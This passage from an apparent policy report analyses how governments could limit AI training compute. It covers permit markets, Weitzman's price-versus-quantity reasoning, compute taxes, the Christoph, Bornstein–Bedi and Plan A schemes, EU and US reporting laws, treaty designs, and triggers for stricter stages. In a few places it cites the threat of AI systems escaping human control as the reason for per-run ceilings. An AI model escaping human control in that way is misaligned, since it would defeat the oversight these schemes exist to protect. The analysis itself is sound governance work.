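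A market this concentrated may have too few trades to produce a reliable price. Belfield expects companies to attempt a frontier run only once or twice a year, so months could pass without anyone needing permits. A large purchase would also reveal to rivals that a big run was coming, which might deter buyers.

A large company may also be able to set the price of permits. In a competitive market, the initial allocation of permits affects who gains financially but not who ends up holding them, because companies trade until each permit is with whoever values it most. Robert Hahn showed in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) that this is no longer true when one company is big enough to move the price. The result is then efficient only if that company starts with exactly the number of permits it would have used in a competitive market. If it starts with more, it sells too few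 in order to keep the price high, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few in order to keep the price low.

Suppose one large developer and a group of small ones share 100 permits. Each side values its first permit at about $100 million and each further permit at $1 million less than the one before. The most efficient outcome is for each side to use 50 permits, at a price of $50 million each.

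If the large developer uses q permits, the small ones have 100 − q between them and will pay q million dollars for the last one. A large developer that starts with A permits therefore gains, in millions of dollars:

100q − q²/2 + q(A − q)

The first two terms are the value of the permits it uses, and the last is what it earns by selling the rest or pays to buy more. The total is greatest when q = (100 + A)/3.

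| Permits it starts with | Permits it uses | Price of a permit | What it trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | $40 million | Buys 20 instead of 30 |
| 50 | 50 | $50 million | Nothing |
| 80 | 60 | $60 million | Sells 20 instead of 30 |

When the large developer starts with 80 permits, the waste is small, at just over 1 per cent of the total value of all the compute. But the large company in Hahn's model cares only about the cost of permits. Misiolek and Elder (1989) considered companies that also compete for customers, and found that a large one might hold extra permits to keep them from its rivals. This was less of a worry for sulphur dioxide, because most American power companies then had local monopolies. The danger is greater with AI developers, because they compete for the same customers around the world.

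A regulator could limit how many permits one company may hold, or sell permits at regular auctions. It could not easily use Hahn's solution, because it would need to know in advance how much compute each developer would use in a competitive market.

### If ten developers become hundreds

The number of developers above a fixed threshold will probably grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. One company usually makes several of these models. At the mid-2025 ratio of 33 models to twelve developers, there would be roughly 85 developers in 2030, with a range from 22 to 190.

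If the law tried to cover every model with a given ability, better training methods would bring many more developers under it. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at $70 million. If the compute needed for the same ability fell threefold a year, an equally capable model would cost under $3 million to train after three years, even if chips did not get cheaper.

Belfield answers that the frontier keeps getting more expensive, so few companies will be able to stay there. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In Epoch's central projection, only 11 models in 2030 are within a factor of ten of the largest training run. A threshold that rose with the frontier could therefore keep the list short, and the people who drafted the European Commission's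 code asked for the EU's threshold to be updated for this reason.

A government can safely raise a threshold only if the danger comes from being at the frontier. If it comes from a particular ability, that ability remains as dangerous when a hundred companies can afford it. The ceiling would then have to stay where it was or come down, and the advantages of regulating only a few developers would fade as their number grew. Permanent teams of 7 to 20 officials per developer would require about 600 to 1,700 people for 85 developers. Having more developers would also make the permit market more competitive and reduce any one company's influence over the regulator, though the leading companies might already have written the rules by then.

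The second stage of the sulphur dioxide programme suggests that a regulator can handle thousands of sites if each has a standard meter and reports automatically. That is a reason to agree on how to count compute, and to build the reporting system, while there are only a dozen developers to persuade. Metering would not help with the closer inspection of methods and safeguards that a licence requires. The ozone treaty suggests an alternative to inspecting every developer. Under it, governments limited the few companies that made ozone-depleting gases instead of supervising everyone who owned a refrigerator or a spray can. Even fewer companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could limit them in the same way.

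## Tax, ceiling or tradable permits for compute

A limit on chip production would hold down the world's total computing power, but it would not determine how much of that power developers may use for training. A government could tax training compute, cap the total and issue permits for it, or set a ceiling for each run. A tax would set the charge per unit of compute but not the amount used, a cap would limit the total but not the size of each run, and a ceiling would limit the size of each run but not the number of runs.

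| Instrument | What the law fixes | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | The price of each unit of compute | Total compute and the size of the largest run |
| Aggregate cap with permits | Total compute | The price of a permit and the size of the largest run, which could use up the whole cap |
| Per-run ceiling | The size of the largest run | The number of runs, total compute and the cost to developers |

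### When a price beats a quantity

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator should set a price and when it should set an amount. If the regulator knew companies' costs exactly, the choice would not matter, because it could pick the price that led to the amount it wanted. In practice, it has to choose before it knows those costs.

For compute, think of the amount as the training compute that developers give up. The benefit is the harm this prevents, and the cost is the value of the runs that don't happen. Suppose a popular new product makes training more profitable than the regulator expected. Under a tax, developers give up less compute than planned. Under a cap, they give up the planned amount, however much it costs them. Weitzman's formula compares the money that a tax saves with the harm that it lets through:

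Δ = (σ² / 2C″²)(B″ + C″)

- Δ is the expected advantage of the best tax over the best cap. If it is positive, the tax is better. If it is negative, the cap is better.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, which is the cost of giving up one more unit.
- C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as developers give up more. It is positive.
- B″ is the rate at which the benefit of giving up one more unit changes. It is negative, because the first cuts prevent the most harm.

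If σ² = 2 and C″ = 1, the fraction equals 1. If B″ is −4, Δ = −4 + 1 = −3, and the cap is better. If B″ is −0.5, Δ = −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, and the tax is better. The flexibility of the tax is worth 1 in both cases, but the loss from giving up the wrong amount of compute is 4 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A larger σ² increases the size of Δ but never changes which instrument is better.

The formula assumes that the regulator's errors about cost are unrelated to its errors about harm. That is doubtful for compute, because a breakthrough in training methods could make a large run both more profitable and more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would then train more even though the danger had grown. Robert Stavins showed in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996) that a link of this kind favours limits on quantity. The corrected formula subtracts the covariance of the two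 errors (a measure of how far they move together) divided by C″. A covariance of 1 would turn the +0.5 above into −0.5, making the cap the better choice.

### A danger point nobody has located

Economists who prefer a carbon tax often use Weitzman's reasoning. Warming depends on more than a century of accumulated emissions, so one year's total barely changes the damage done by the next tonne, and B″ is close to zero. Compute could be very different, because models might become able to escape human control at a certain scale. Nearly all the benefit of a limit would then come from staying below that scale. B″ would be steeply negative there, and a price would be a poor safeguard because a developer might decide to pay it.

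But this argument depends on the size of a single training run, so a sharp danger threshold is a reason for a per-run ceiling. It is only a weak reason for tradable permits unless the law also includes a ceiling.

The calculation changes again if the regulator doesn't know where the danger point lies. Suppose it believes that a disaster costing $9 trillion will follow once a run passes some point, equally likely to be anywhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Each further 10^26 FLOP in that range then adds a one-in-nine chance of disaster. Expected harm rises linearly, so B″ is zero and the formula favours a tax. But the tax would have to be $1 trillion for each 10^26 FLOP, about 14,000 times what Heim and Koessler estimate for the hardware time. Nobody would pay that, so the tax would work as a ban. A sceptic who saw a one-in-a-million chance that such a point exists would set the tax at $1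 million for each 10^26 FLOP, which a large developer would hardly notice.

So for extreme risks, people who disagree about instruments may actually disagree about how likely the disaster is. Measurement can't currently settle that disagreement. To estimate B″, a regulator would need to know how danger grows with compute, and nobody can safely train a series of ever more dangerous models to find out. To estimate C″, it would need to know how much each additional unit of compute is worth to developers, who keep such figures secret and would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. Both slopes also shift as training methods improve.

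### What a compute tax would do

Suppose a government charged $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP of training. The developer of a 10^26 FLOP model would owe $100 million, which would more than double the hardware cost of the training run. A small developer might give up. A company that had already spent tens of billions of dollars on chips would probably pay, especially if it feared a rival would. The tax would also weaken as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, the tax on an equally capable model would drop from $100 million to under $4 million in three years.

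Most published tax proposals have other aims. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want to replace the income tax revenue that governments would lose if AI took over much human work. They favour a token tax, a percentage added to the price customers pay for a model's output. The customer's country of residence would collect it, so states without AI companies would benefit too. The tax would not apply to training or to AI services sold between businesses.

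They also consider a tax on FLOP, which they concede may be easier to audit than a tax on tokens. Tokens are an awkward unit because the same sentence can produce different counts in different models and languages, and models may generate reasoning that the customer never sees. Their main objection to a FLOP tax is that a developer who halved the arithmetic needed for the same output would pay half the tax, although the output would displace just as much human work. A safety regulator would face the same problem, because the tax on an equally dangerous model would also halve.

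Taxes on electricity would do even less to restrain frontier training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to cut pollution. If 100,000 chips ran for 29 days and each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the tax would be about $5 million, or roughly 7 per cent of the hardware cost of a 10^26 FLOP run.

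A tax would be particularly weak in a treaty. A government could collect it as agreed and then return the money to its leading developer as a subsidy. If the developer were a state body, the government would be paying itself. Trading partners might also retaliate against the tax. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs on countries that taxed its digital companies, and they suggest that a group of willing states, such as the EU, would be harder to intimidate than a single state.

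### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

In the scheme Christoph proposed in February 2026, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It then caps the total compute for those runs over a set period and issues permits, some or all by auction. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their findings determine a multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs for each unit of compute. Developers may trade permits. The regulator audits developers at random, and penalties increase for repeated breaches.

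Christoph does not give values for the multiplier, so the figures here are only illustrative. One permit covers 10^24 FLOP and costs $1 million.

| | Developer with strong safeguards | Developer with weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Permits before weighting | 100 | 100 |
| Multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Permits required | 80 | 150 |
| Cost | $80 million | $150 million |

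The developer with weak safeguards could save $70 million a run by matching its rival's safeguards, so it would have reason to spend up to that much on security and testing. This incentive is the scheme's main attraction, since an ordinary compute tax would charge both developers the same and give neither a reason to be careful.

The weighting also loosens the cap. A supply of 300 permits covers 2 × 10^26 FLOP if every developer has a multiplier of 1.5, but 3.75 × 10^26 if every multiplier is 0.8. That is reasonable as long as the multiplier reflects real danger. If companies merely learn to score well, total compute rises with no gain in safety. The regulator could issue fewer permits as average scores improved, but developers that had paid for better safeguards would feel cheated.

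Timing is another difficulty, because a developer needs its permits before the training run, when there is no model to test. Evaluators could judge the developer's security, plans and past conduct at that stage, then test the model later and adjust what the developer pays, but by then the model would already exist.

### Bornstein and Bedi's market for efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi, writing in January 2026, also want cap-and-trade, but to save energy and help small companies compete. They think a limit on compute for developing models would be harsh and unrealistic, so their scheme covers only inference. Companies above a set level of use would receive allowances each year. The allowances would be free because companies might move abroad if they had to buy them. Companies could sell any surplus or save it for later.

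A company receives A = O × B × C allowances, where O is the amount of computing it does, B is a benchmark for energy use per operation, and C is a factor the regulator can use to favour or penalise the company. If a company performs 100 units of computing and both B and C are 1, it receives 100 allowances. If it uses 0.8 units of energy per unit of computing, it needs only 80 allowances and can sell 20. If it uses 1.25 units, it needs 125 and has to buy 25.

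To show that this reduces computing, they model a company that chooses its amount of computing, x, to make the following as large as possible:

−x^(−k) − ax

The term x^(−k) stands for the errors in the model's output, which shrink as the company uses more compute, x, at a rate set by k. Each unit of compute costs a, and the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If permits trade at a price b, each unit the company uses takes a permit it could have sold, so the unit's full cost is a + b and the best choice becomes x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

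With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 units of compute without permits. If permits cost 0.01 per unit, it uses about 7.1. A company that starts with 10 permits sells 2.9 of them, and one that starts with 5 buys 2.1. Both use the same amount because usage depends on the permit price, and the free allowance affects only the company's wealth.

The result depends on the permit price staying above zero, which is assumed without explanation. If every company were identical and received 10 permits, all would want to sell and none would want to buy, so the price would fall to zero and each company would go back to using 10 units. A real cap would have to be tight enough to make permits scarce. But the allowances in this scheme grow with each company's own computing, much as the baselines in Australia's Safeguard Mechanism rise with production, so the scheme sets no fixed total.

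A charge on inference alone might backfire as a safety measure, because it makes training relatively cheaper and a company with idle chips could use them to train a larger model. AI Futures Project's plan for pacing the US frontier would instead push compute toward inference, by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers.

### Plan A's permits for compute and robots

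AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a much larger market. In its year-by-year scenario, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast summary, the team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

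In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can inspect. They set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at the level of the best human experts while researchers work on making more powerful systems safe.

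They also limit how fast computing power and robots may multiply. Alexander explains that without such limits, an economy growing by 150 per cent a year would be nine times the size of one growing by 100 per cent after a decade, and could crush it. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau describes how governments would auction permits for the scarce capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens.

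Accounts of the limit differ. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, quotes a cap that lets production of robots and compute quadruple each year, while the podcast summary refers to one doubling a year. Over five years, production would grow 1,024-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second. The review also quotes 2032 caps for the United States of 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, with robot permits costing around $200,000 each. Selling 80 million permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for every American.

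A cap that high would not prevent a dangerous training run. At 40 per cent of top speed, 5 billion H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 50 seconds. Plan A relies on the ceiling on capability for safety, and uses the permits to slow the economic upheaval, keep the two countries in balance and raise money. Consumer chips would not need permits at first. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would consider requiring permits for them, or a redesign that made them useless for training, if output seemed likely to reach about twice current levels.

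Critics disagree about whether the plan restrains too much or too little. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI approvingly called it the most accelerationist plan anyone had yet spelled out in detail. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worries that the plan holds back better algorithms while chips accumulate. If the deal then collapsed, those chips would be ready for a sudden race, a danger he compares to dry tinder. The favourable review answers that researchers would by then know more about making AI safe, which might matter more than the speed of the race. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement proposed instead limiting the supply of compute heavily and putting less effort into stopping new algorithms, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

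Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects that permits would let a small elite decide how much compute the world may have and create a shortage from which the state profits. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the Plan A team denies wanting a central planner and says the plan would spread power among more companies and countries and let the public inspect the evidence behind each ban. Krier also doubts that the economy would grow by 50 per cent in 2032 or that permits could pay for such large dividends. The team replies that it has published its reasons and that he does not engage with them. If Krier is right about growth, demand for permits would be weaker, and the dividend, which is supposed to keep voters loyal to the plan, would shrink.

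The favourable review expects dividing the caps between countries to be the hardest part to negotiate. It argues that a per-person limit would reduce China's lead over the United States, that the United States would object to caps based on the numbers each country had at the time of the agreement, and that the parties would dispute what counts as a robot. It suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes except bargaining and threats between presidents. A member of the team replied that even this would improve on the present situation and invited better suggestions. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that an American president could not impose the plan by order alone, because private companies own the data centres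 and Congress and the courts would have a say.

### Selling the most dangerous run to the highest bidder

Christoph argues that trade sends scarce compute to its most valuable uses, but it could also concentrate compute in the enormous training runs that regulators fear most. Trading works for carbon dioxide because every tonne does the same damage. A unit of compute, however, may be much more dangerous in one enormous run than in ten modest ones, and the developer willing to pay most for it may be the one planning the enormous run.

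One reply is to require more permits per FLOP for large runs. A developer might need one permit for each 10^24 FLOP up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and three for each 10^24 FLOP beyond that. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 200 permits instead of 100. This would discourage large runs without preventing them, since a rich enough company could still buy the permits. Only a per-run ceiling would prevent them, and once a law has one, tradable permits can safely be used just to limit total compute.

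### Gaming the risk score

Companies have an incentive to manipulate a multiplier that can nearly halve their bill. Christoph cites banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier loans, as proof that governments can manage such a system, but the record there is mixed. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks allowed to estimate the risk of their loans with their own models systematically understated it, and that those with more to gain understated it more.

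Christoph's version is better protected, because outsiders would do the scoring. It would help further if the regulator chose and paid the evaluators, as the ARI plan proposes for inspectors. But banks can check a risk estimate against decades of defaults, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so an evaluator who scored too generously might never find out. A cautious regulator could set the multiplier's minimum at 1, so that it could only raise the number of permits required and a flattering score would never allow more compute than the unweighted cap.

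### Governments that live off compute

A government that earns a lot from compute may come to want more of it. Irwin and colleagues raise a related worry about rentier states, which live on oil income and have less reason to care for their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. The revenue from compute could become very large. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that if AI could do all essential work, a rising share of income would go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. Permits and taxes on this capital would then be among the few effective ways to reduce inequality, and among the hardest sources of revenue for a government to give up.

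However, a government can earn more from a tighter cap if the permit price rises enough. If it cuts the supply from 100 permits to 80 and the price rises from $10 million to $15 million, its income grows from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. The EU has earned large sums from auctions while lowering its carbon cap. Under a fixed-rate tax, the government always earns more when developers use more compute, which gives it a financial reason to allow more.

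Paying the money to citizens keeps it from the treasury but gives voters the same interest. This is a particular problem for Plan A, whose dividend Alexander describes as pegged to compute. A voter whose income rises with the number of chips is unlikely to welcome a pause in making them. A fixed dividend, or one that rose when governments tightened the cap, would be safer.

### Would a fixed price be a good start?

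Australia's carbon scheme began with a fixed price, but none of the three permit schemes does. The case for a fixed price is that it would let a government start before anyone agreed on a cap. Developers would have to meter their compute accurately to pay the charge, and the regulator could use their response to the price to make a first estimate of C″. The revenue could pay for inspectors.

A regulator might learn little about the cost of restraint from how developers respond to a compute tax. With a dozen developers, one company's decision could swing the result. A company that trains a model mainly because a rival is doing so will hardly react to a moderate tax, but it might readily accept a cap that also bound the rival. Its response to the tax would therefore make restraint look more expensive than it is.

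The greater problem is that a developer expecting a cap in three years could train its largest models during the first stage, pay the charge and go on selling them after the cap takes effect. A power company, by contrast, can't burn next year's coal early and deliver the electricity later. If the developer also expected free permits in proportion to past use, it would have a second reason to train early. Auctioning every permit would remove that second reason, but the developer could still sell the models it had already trained.

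Australia's fixed carbon price postponed an argument about how much pollution to allow. A few years of uncapped emissions add only a little to the large stock of carbon already in the atmosphere, but a few years without a limit on compute could let someone train the model that the later limit was meant to prevent. A charge could still be useful from the start if the law paired it with a ceiling on each training run, and governments could add a cap and permits later if total compute became a concern. They would have to agree on the largest permitted run before the first stage began, rather than putting off the hard decision about limits as Australia did.

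## The order of the stages and what moves a scheme to the next one

Most plans for limiting training compute begin with reporting duties and add harder limits later. The European Union and several American states have already enacted reporting duties. The plans differ more on what should come next, and on whether a date, a test result, an accident or a rival's consent should trigger it.

### Reporting rules in Europe and America

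| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | August 2025; Commission can enforce from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
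| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, pending) | 10^26 FLOP | Publish model reports, report serious incidents; audits and outside verification for larger companies | Frameworks and audits due one year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day |

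A safety framework is a company's written plan for managing severe risks. California and New York require one only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has a related law, SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups with the California and New York laws.

The penalties under these laws differ greatly. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million in the EU, but at most about $1 million for a single violation in California.

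The EU phased in its AI Act by date. The Act became law in August 2024. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to take effect in August 2026. Days before the deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027. It also gave makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, until August 2028. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The dates did not change for the duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

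### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and said a combined AI bill could be ready for a House vote in December.

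The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier keeps the duties of the one below:

- Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
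- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

Under staging by company, each company takes on stricter duties as it grows, without a new decision by Congress. The trigger is the company's financial accounts, which are harder to dispute than a safety test.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, settles some of the arguments over what to count by including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in the compute total. A new official in the Commerce Department would review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms, but could only raise it. If better methods made it possible to produce dangerous abilities with a run of 10^25 FLOP, the official would have to ask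 Congress for a lower threshold.

The nearest thing to a limit is an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident, of certain listed kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, so together they could stop a model for about four and a half months before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

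This power would not easily become an industry-wide cap, because each order needs a finding about a particular model. It would also be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

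### What each later stage needs from the one before

Reporting usually comes first, followed by a register of training runs, then licences and audits, then a per-run ceiling, and finally an aggregate cap. Plans seldom explain how one step depends on another. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls OpenAI's proposal for a federal law "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would build on the state laws and create federal institutions that can evaluate frontier models. Those institutions must exist before any duty that relies on their evaluations can start.

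A register of training runs needs an agreed method of counting compute and advance notice of each run. The EU comes closest to having this, since a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The FRONTIER Act would register developers, so the government would know whom to watch but not what they plan to train.

To issue licences, a regulator needs the register, tests, and people to carry out those tests. The register lets it know which runs to expect. In the gradual change Belfield describes, companies first notify the government of a planned run, then submit a risk assessment, and later have to argue in a structured document that the run is acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power station does. Eventually they may need approval before they start a run.

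The United States is far from that point. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and Compliance Week notes that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The main federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $15 million, about a fifth of what Heim and Koessler estimate the hardware time for one 10^26 FLOP run would cost. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers that budget too small for systematic assessments.

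A ceiling also requires the register, to show how many runs the ceiling would forbid, and a way to find unreported runs. Belfield mentions a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that fails to answer in time may be running an undeclared job, and the auditor learns nothing about the job.

A government can enforce a ceiling without licences, because officials only need to count operations. Licensing requires them to judge whether a model is safe, which nobody yet does well. The usual order, with licences before a ceiling, therefore puts the harder administrative task first. The reason is mostly political, since a careful developer can keep building under a licence but not under a ceiling. A government in a hurry could go from the register straight to a ceiling and develop licences afterwards.

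An aggregate cap requires the most complete records, because even small runs count toward it. A regulator enforcing a ceiling on individual runs can ignore those far below it. A developer could train a hundred models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10^26, without any of them reaching the EU's threshold. The reporting threshold would therefore have to fall well before the cap took effect.

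### Five designs

Belfield proposes four institutions and gives each its own phases. At home, governments would move from notification to stricter security, then to audits of data centres, and finally to control over the release of models. An international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, would start by helping to test models and later monitor whether countries kept to common safeguards. A Secure Chips Agreement would begin with a register of advanced chips and later add random audits and controls built into the hardware. Countries without certified regulation could not import the chips. A joint project run by the United States and its allies would start as a pilot and gradually take over the remaining frontier training.

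Agreements with adversaries come in the last phase of that joint project. Belfield's design thus stages participation as well as duties, with allies joining first and rivals much later. It relies on access to chips to attract members, an incentive that will weaken for China as its own chip industry grows. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects to the nuclear model in general. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the article credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with stopping others. Still, four in over half a century is slow compared with the spread of most technologies.

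Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, but it would start with the strictest controls once in force. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and the approval rules for smaller runs would apply immediately, as would restrictions on some research into better algorithms. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips from the start. As engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring, governments could allow more uses with fewer inspections. An executive council led by the United States and China could later change the thresholds.

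Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that regulation keeps covering only a few systems. Scher and colleagues go in the opposite direction and start with a low threshold because they fear that even a model well behind the frontier could become dangerous with better methods.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a treaty text in 2023 that sorts training runs into bands by size. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that it sets a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, and that a companion paper would reserve runs above 10^24 FLOP for a single international laboratory. The member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. All the bands would apply from the beginning, so the stages depend on the size of the run. The yearly meeting is the only scheduled opportunity to tighten the bands.

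Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Auditors would examine any model above a compute threshold, along with its developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Governments could adopt some of these measures immediately and add others as research on testing improved. The treaty sets no general ceiling on compute, so developers could keep training larger models until an audit found unacceptable risks. Its protection therefore depends on the quality of the audits.

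The most recent design came from two law scholars, Martin and Kelly, in November 2026. Their *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China, and Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) follows with a governance model. If their argument is right, a scheme could make each country's next stage depend on the other's restraint. But if each country gains by racing whatever the other does, neither would meet that condition for long.

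### Who decides when the next stage begins

| Trigger | Who decides | Ways to delay it | Ways it can misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The legislature, in advance | Amend the law before the date | The regulator is not ready, or the danger has already arrived |
| Measured capability | Whoever designs and runs the tests | Dispute or postpone the tests | The tests miss a dangerous model or condemn a safe one |
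| Serious incident | The regulator, usually after a company's report | Stay silent, or argue over the definition | No warning precedes the disaster, or a scare produces a badly aimed rule |
| Verification readiness | Technical experts and the governments that must trust them | Keep asking for a better method | Methods that work at declared sites miss hidden ones |
| Participation by rival states | The rival governments | Hold out for better terms | A rival joins and cheats, or a country outside the deal catches up |

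A date is the easiest trigger to understand, and companies can plan for it. But Europe's experience shows that officials and companies that are not ready can ask for more time, and that refusing them gets harder as the deadline approaches. A date also stays the same whatever happens, so the drafters have to guess how fast the technology will move. A guess that looked cautious when they wrote the law may be much too slow by the time it applies.

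A **capability trigger** would follow the danger more closely. For example, a ceiling might take effect once a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. But capabilities are hard to measure. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's score considerably, and testers cannot think of every way a model might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe.

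High scores are ambiguous too. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model may answer hard biology questions without being much help to someone trying to make a weapon. He suggests starting with the evidence that would persuade a policymaker to act, then designing tests to look for it. One such test might be a randomised trial in which only some novices have the model's help. This would be more convincing than a quiz, but it takes months, and by then developers may have a stronger model.

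Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model was safe. An inconclusive test would then stop training, whereas it would let training continue if the government had to prove danger. When a test is used to trigger a stricter stage, who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the test itself.

Another possible measure is how far AI systems have taken over AI research. ARI's *Governing Innovation at the Frontier* recommends that developers give the government confidential figures on this every quarter and report important changes within four business days. These reports would reveal a sudden acceleration sooner than tests on released models would. But they would come from companies with an interest in avoiding the next stage, so the government would need auditors to check them.

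### Incidents as triggers

A serious accident can create support for rules that previously seemed impossible. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) sets a scenario for a slowdown just after such a "warning shot". A law could state in advance which incidents would bring a ceiling into force.

The regulator first has to hear about the incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses several 2026 cases involving OpenAI. The company did not report a May incident at RubyGems, a software distribution service. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The article attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty about what companies must report.

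That was under a law in which a report leads mainly to more questions. If a report could trigger a ceiling for the whole industry, a company would have much more reason to read the definition narrowly, and its competitors would be just as unhappy about a report. Protecting whistleblowers and requiring cloud providers and victims to report would help, because the trigger would then depend less on the company that caused the accident.

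Deciding how serious an incident must be to trigger the next stage is also difficult. If the threshold were so low that a stolen password could trigger a stage, alarms would be frequent and the scheme would soon lose support. A threshold of 50 deaths might be too high. Under the FRONTIER Act, a finding that those deaths are imminent is enough, but somebody has to recognise the risk in time. The bill would give a verifier that did so 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary.

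An incident trigger is least useful against the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues, a system that could permanently escape human control, because there might be no smaller incident first to serve as a warning. It makes sense to add such a trigger to a scheme that is already moving through its stages, but not to wait for an incident before acting.

### Waiting for verification or for rivals

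Many governments will not accept a ceiling until they can check that others obey it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of compute, and its split between training and inference, among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of commitments the two countries are willing to make.

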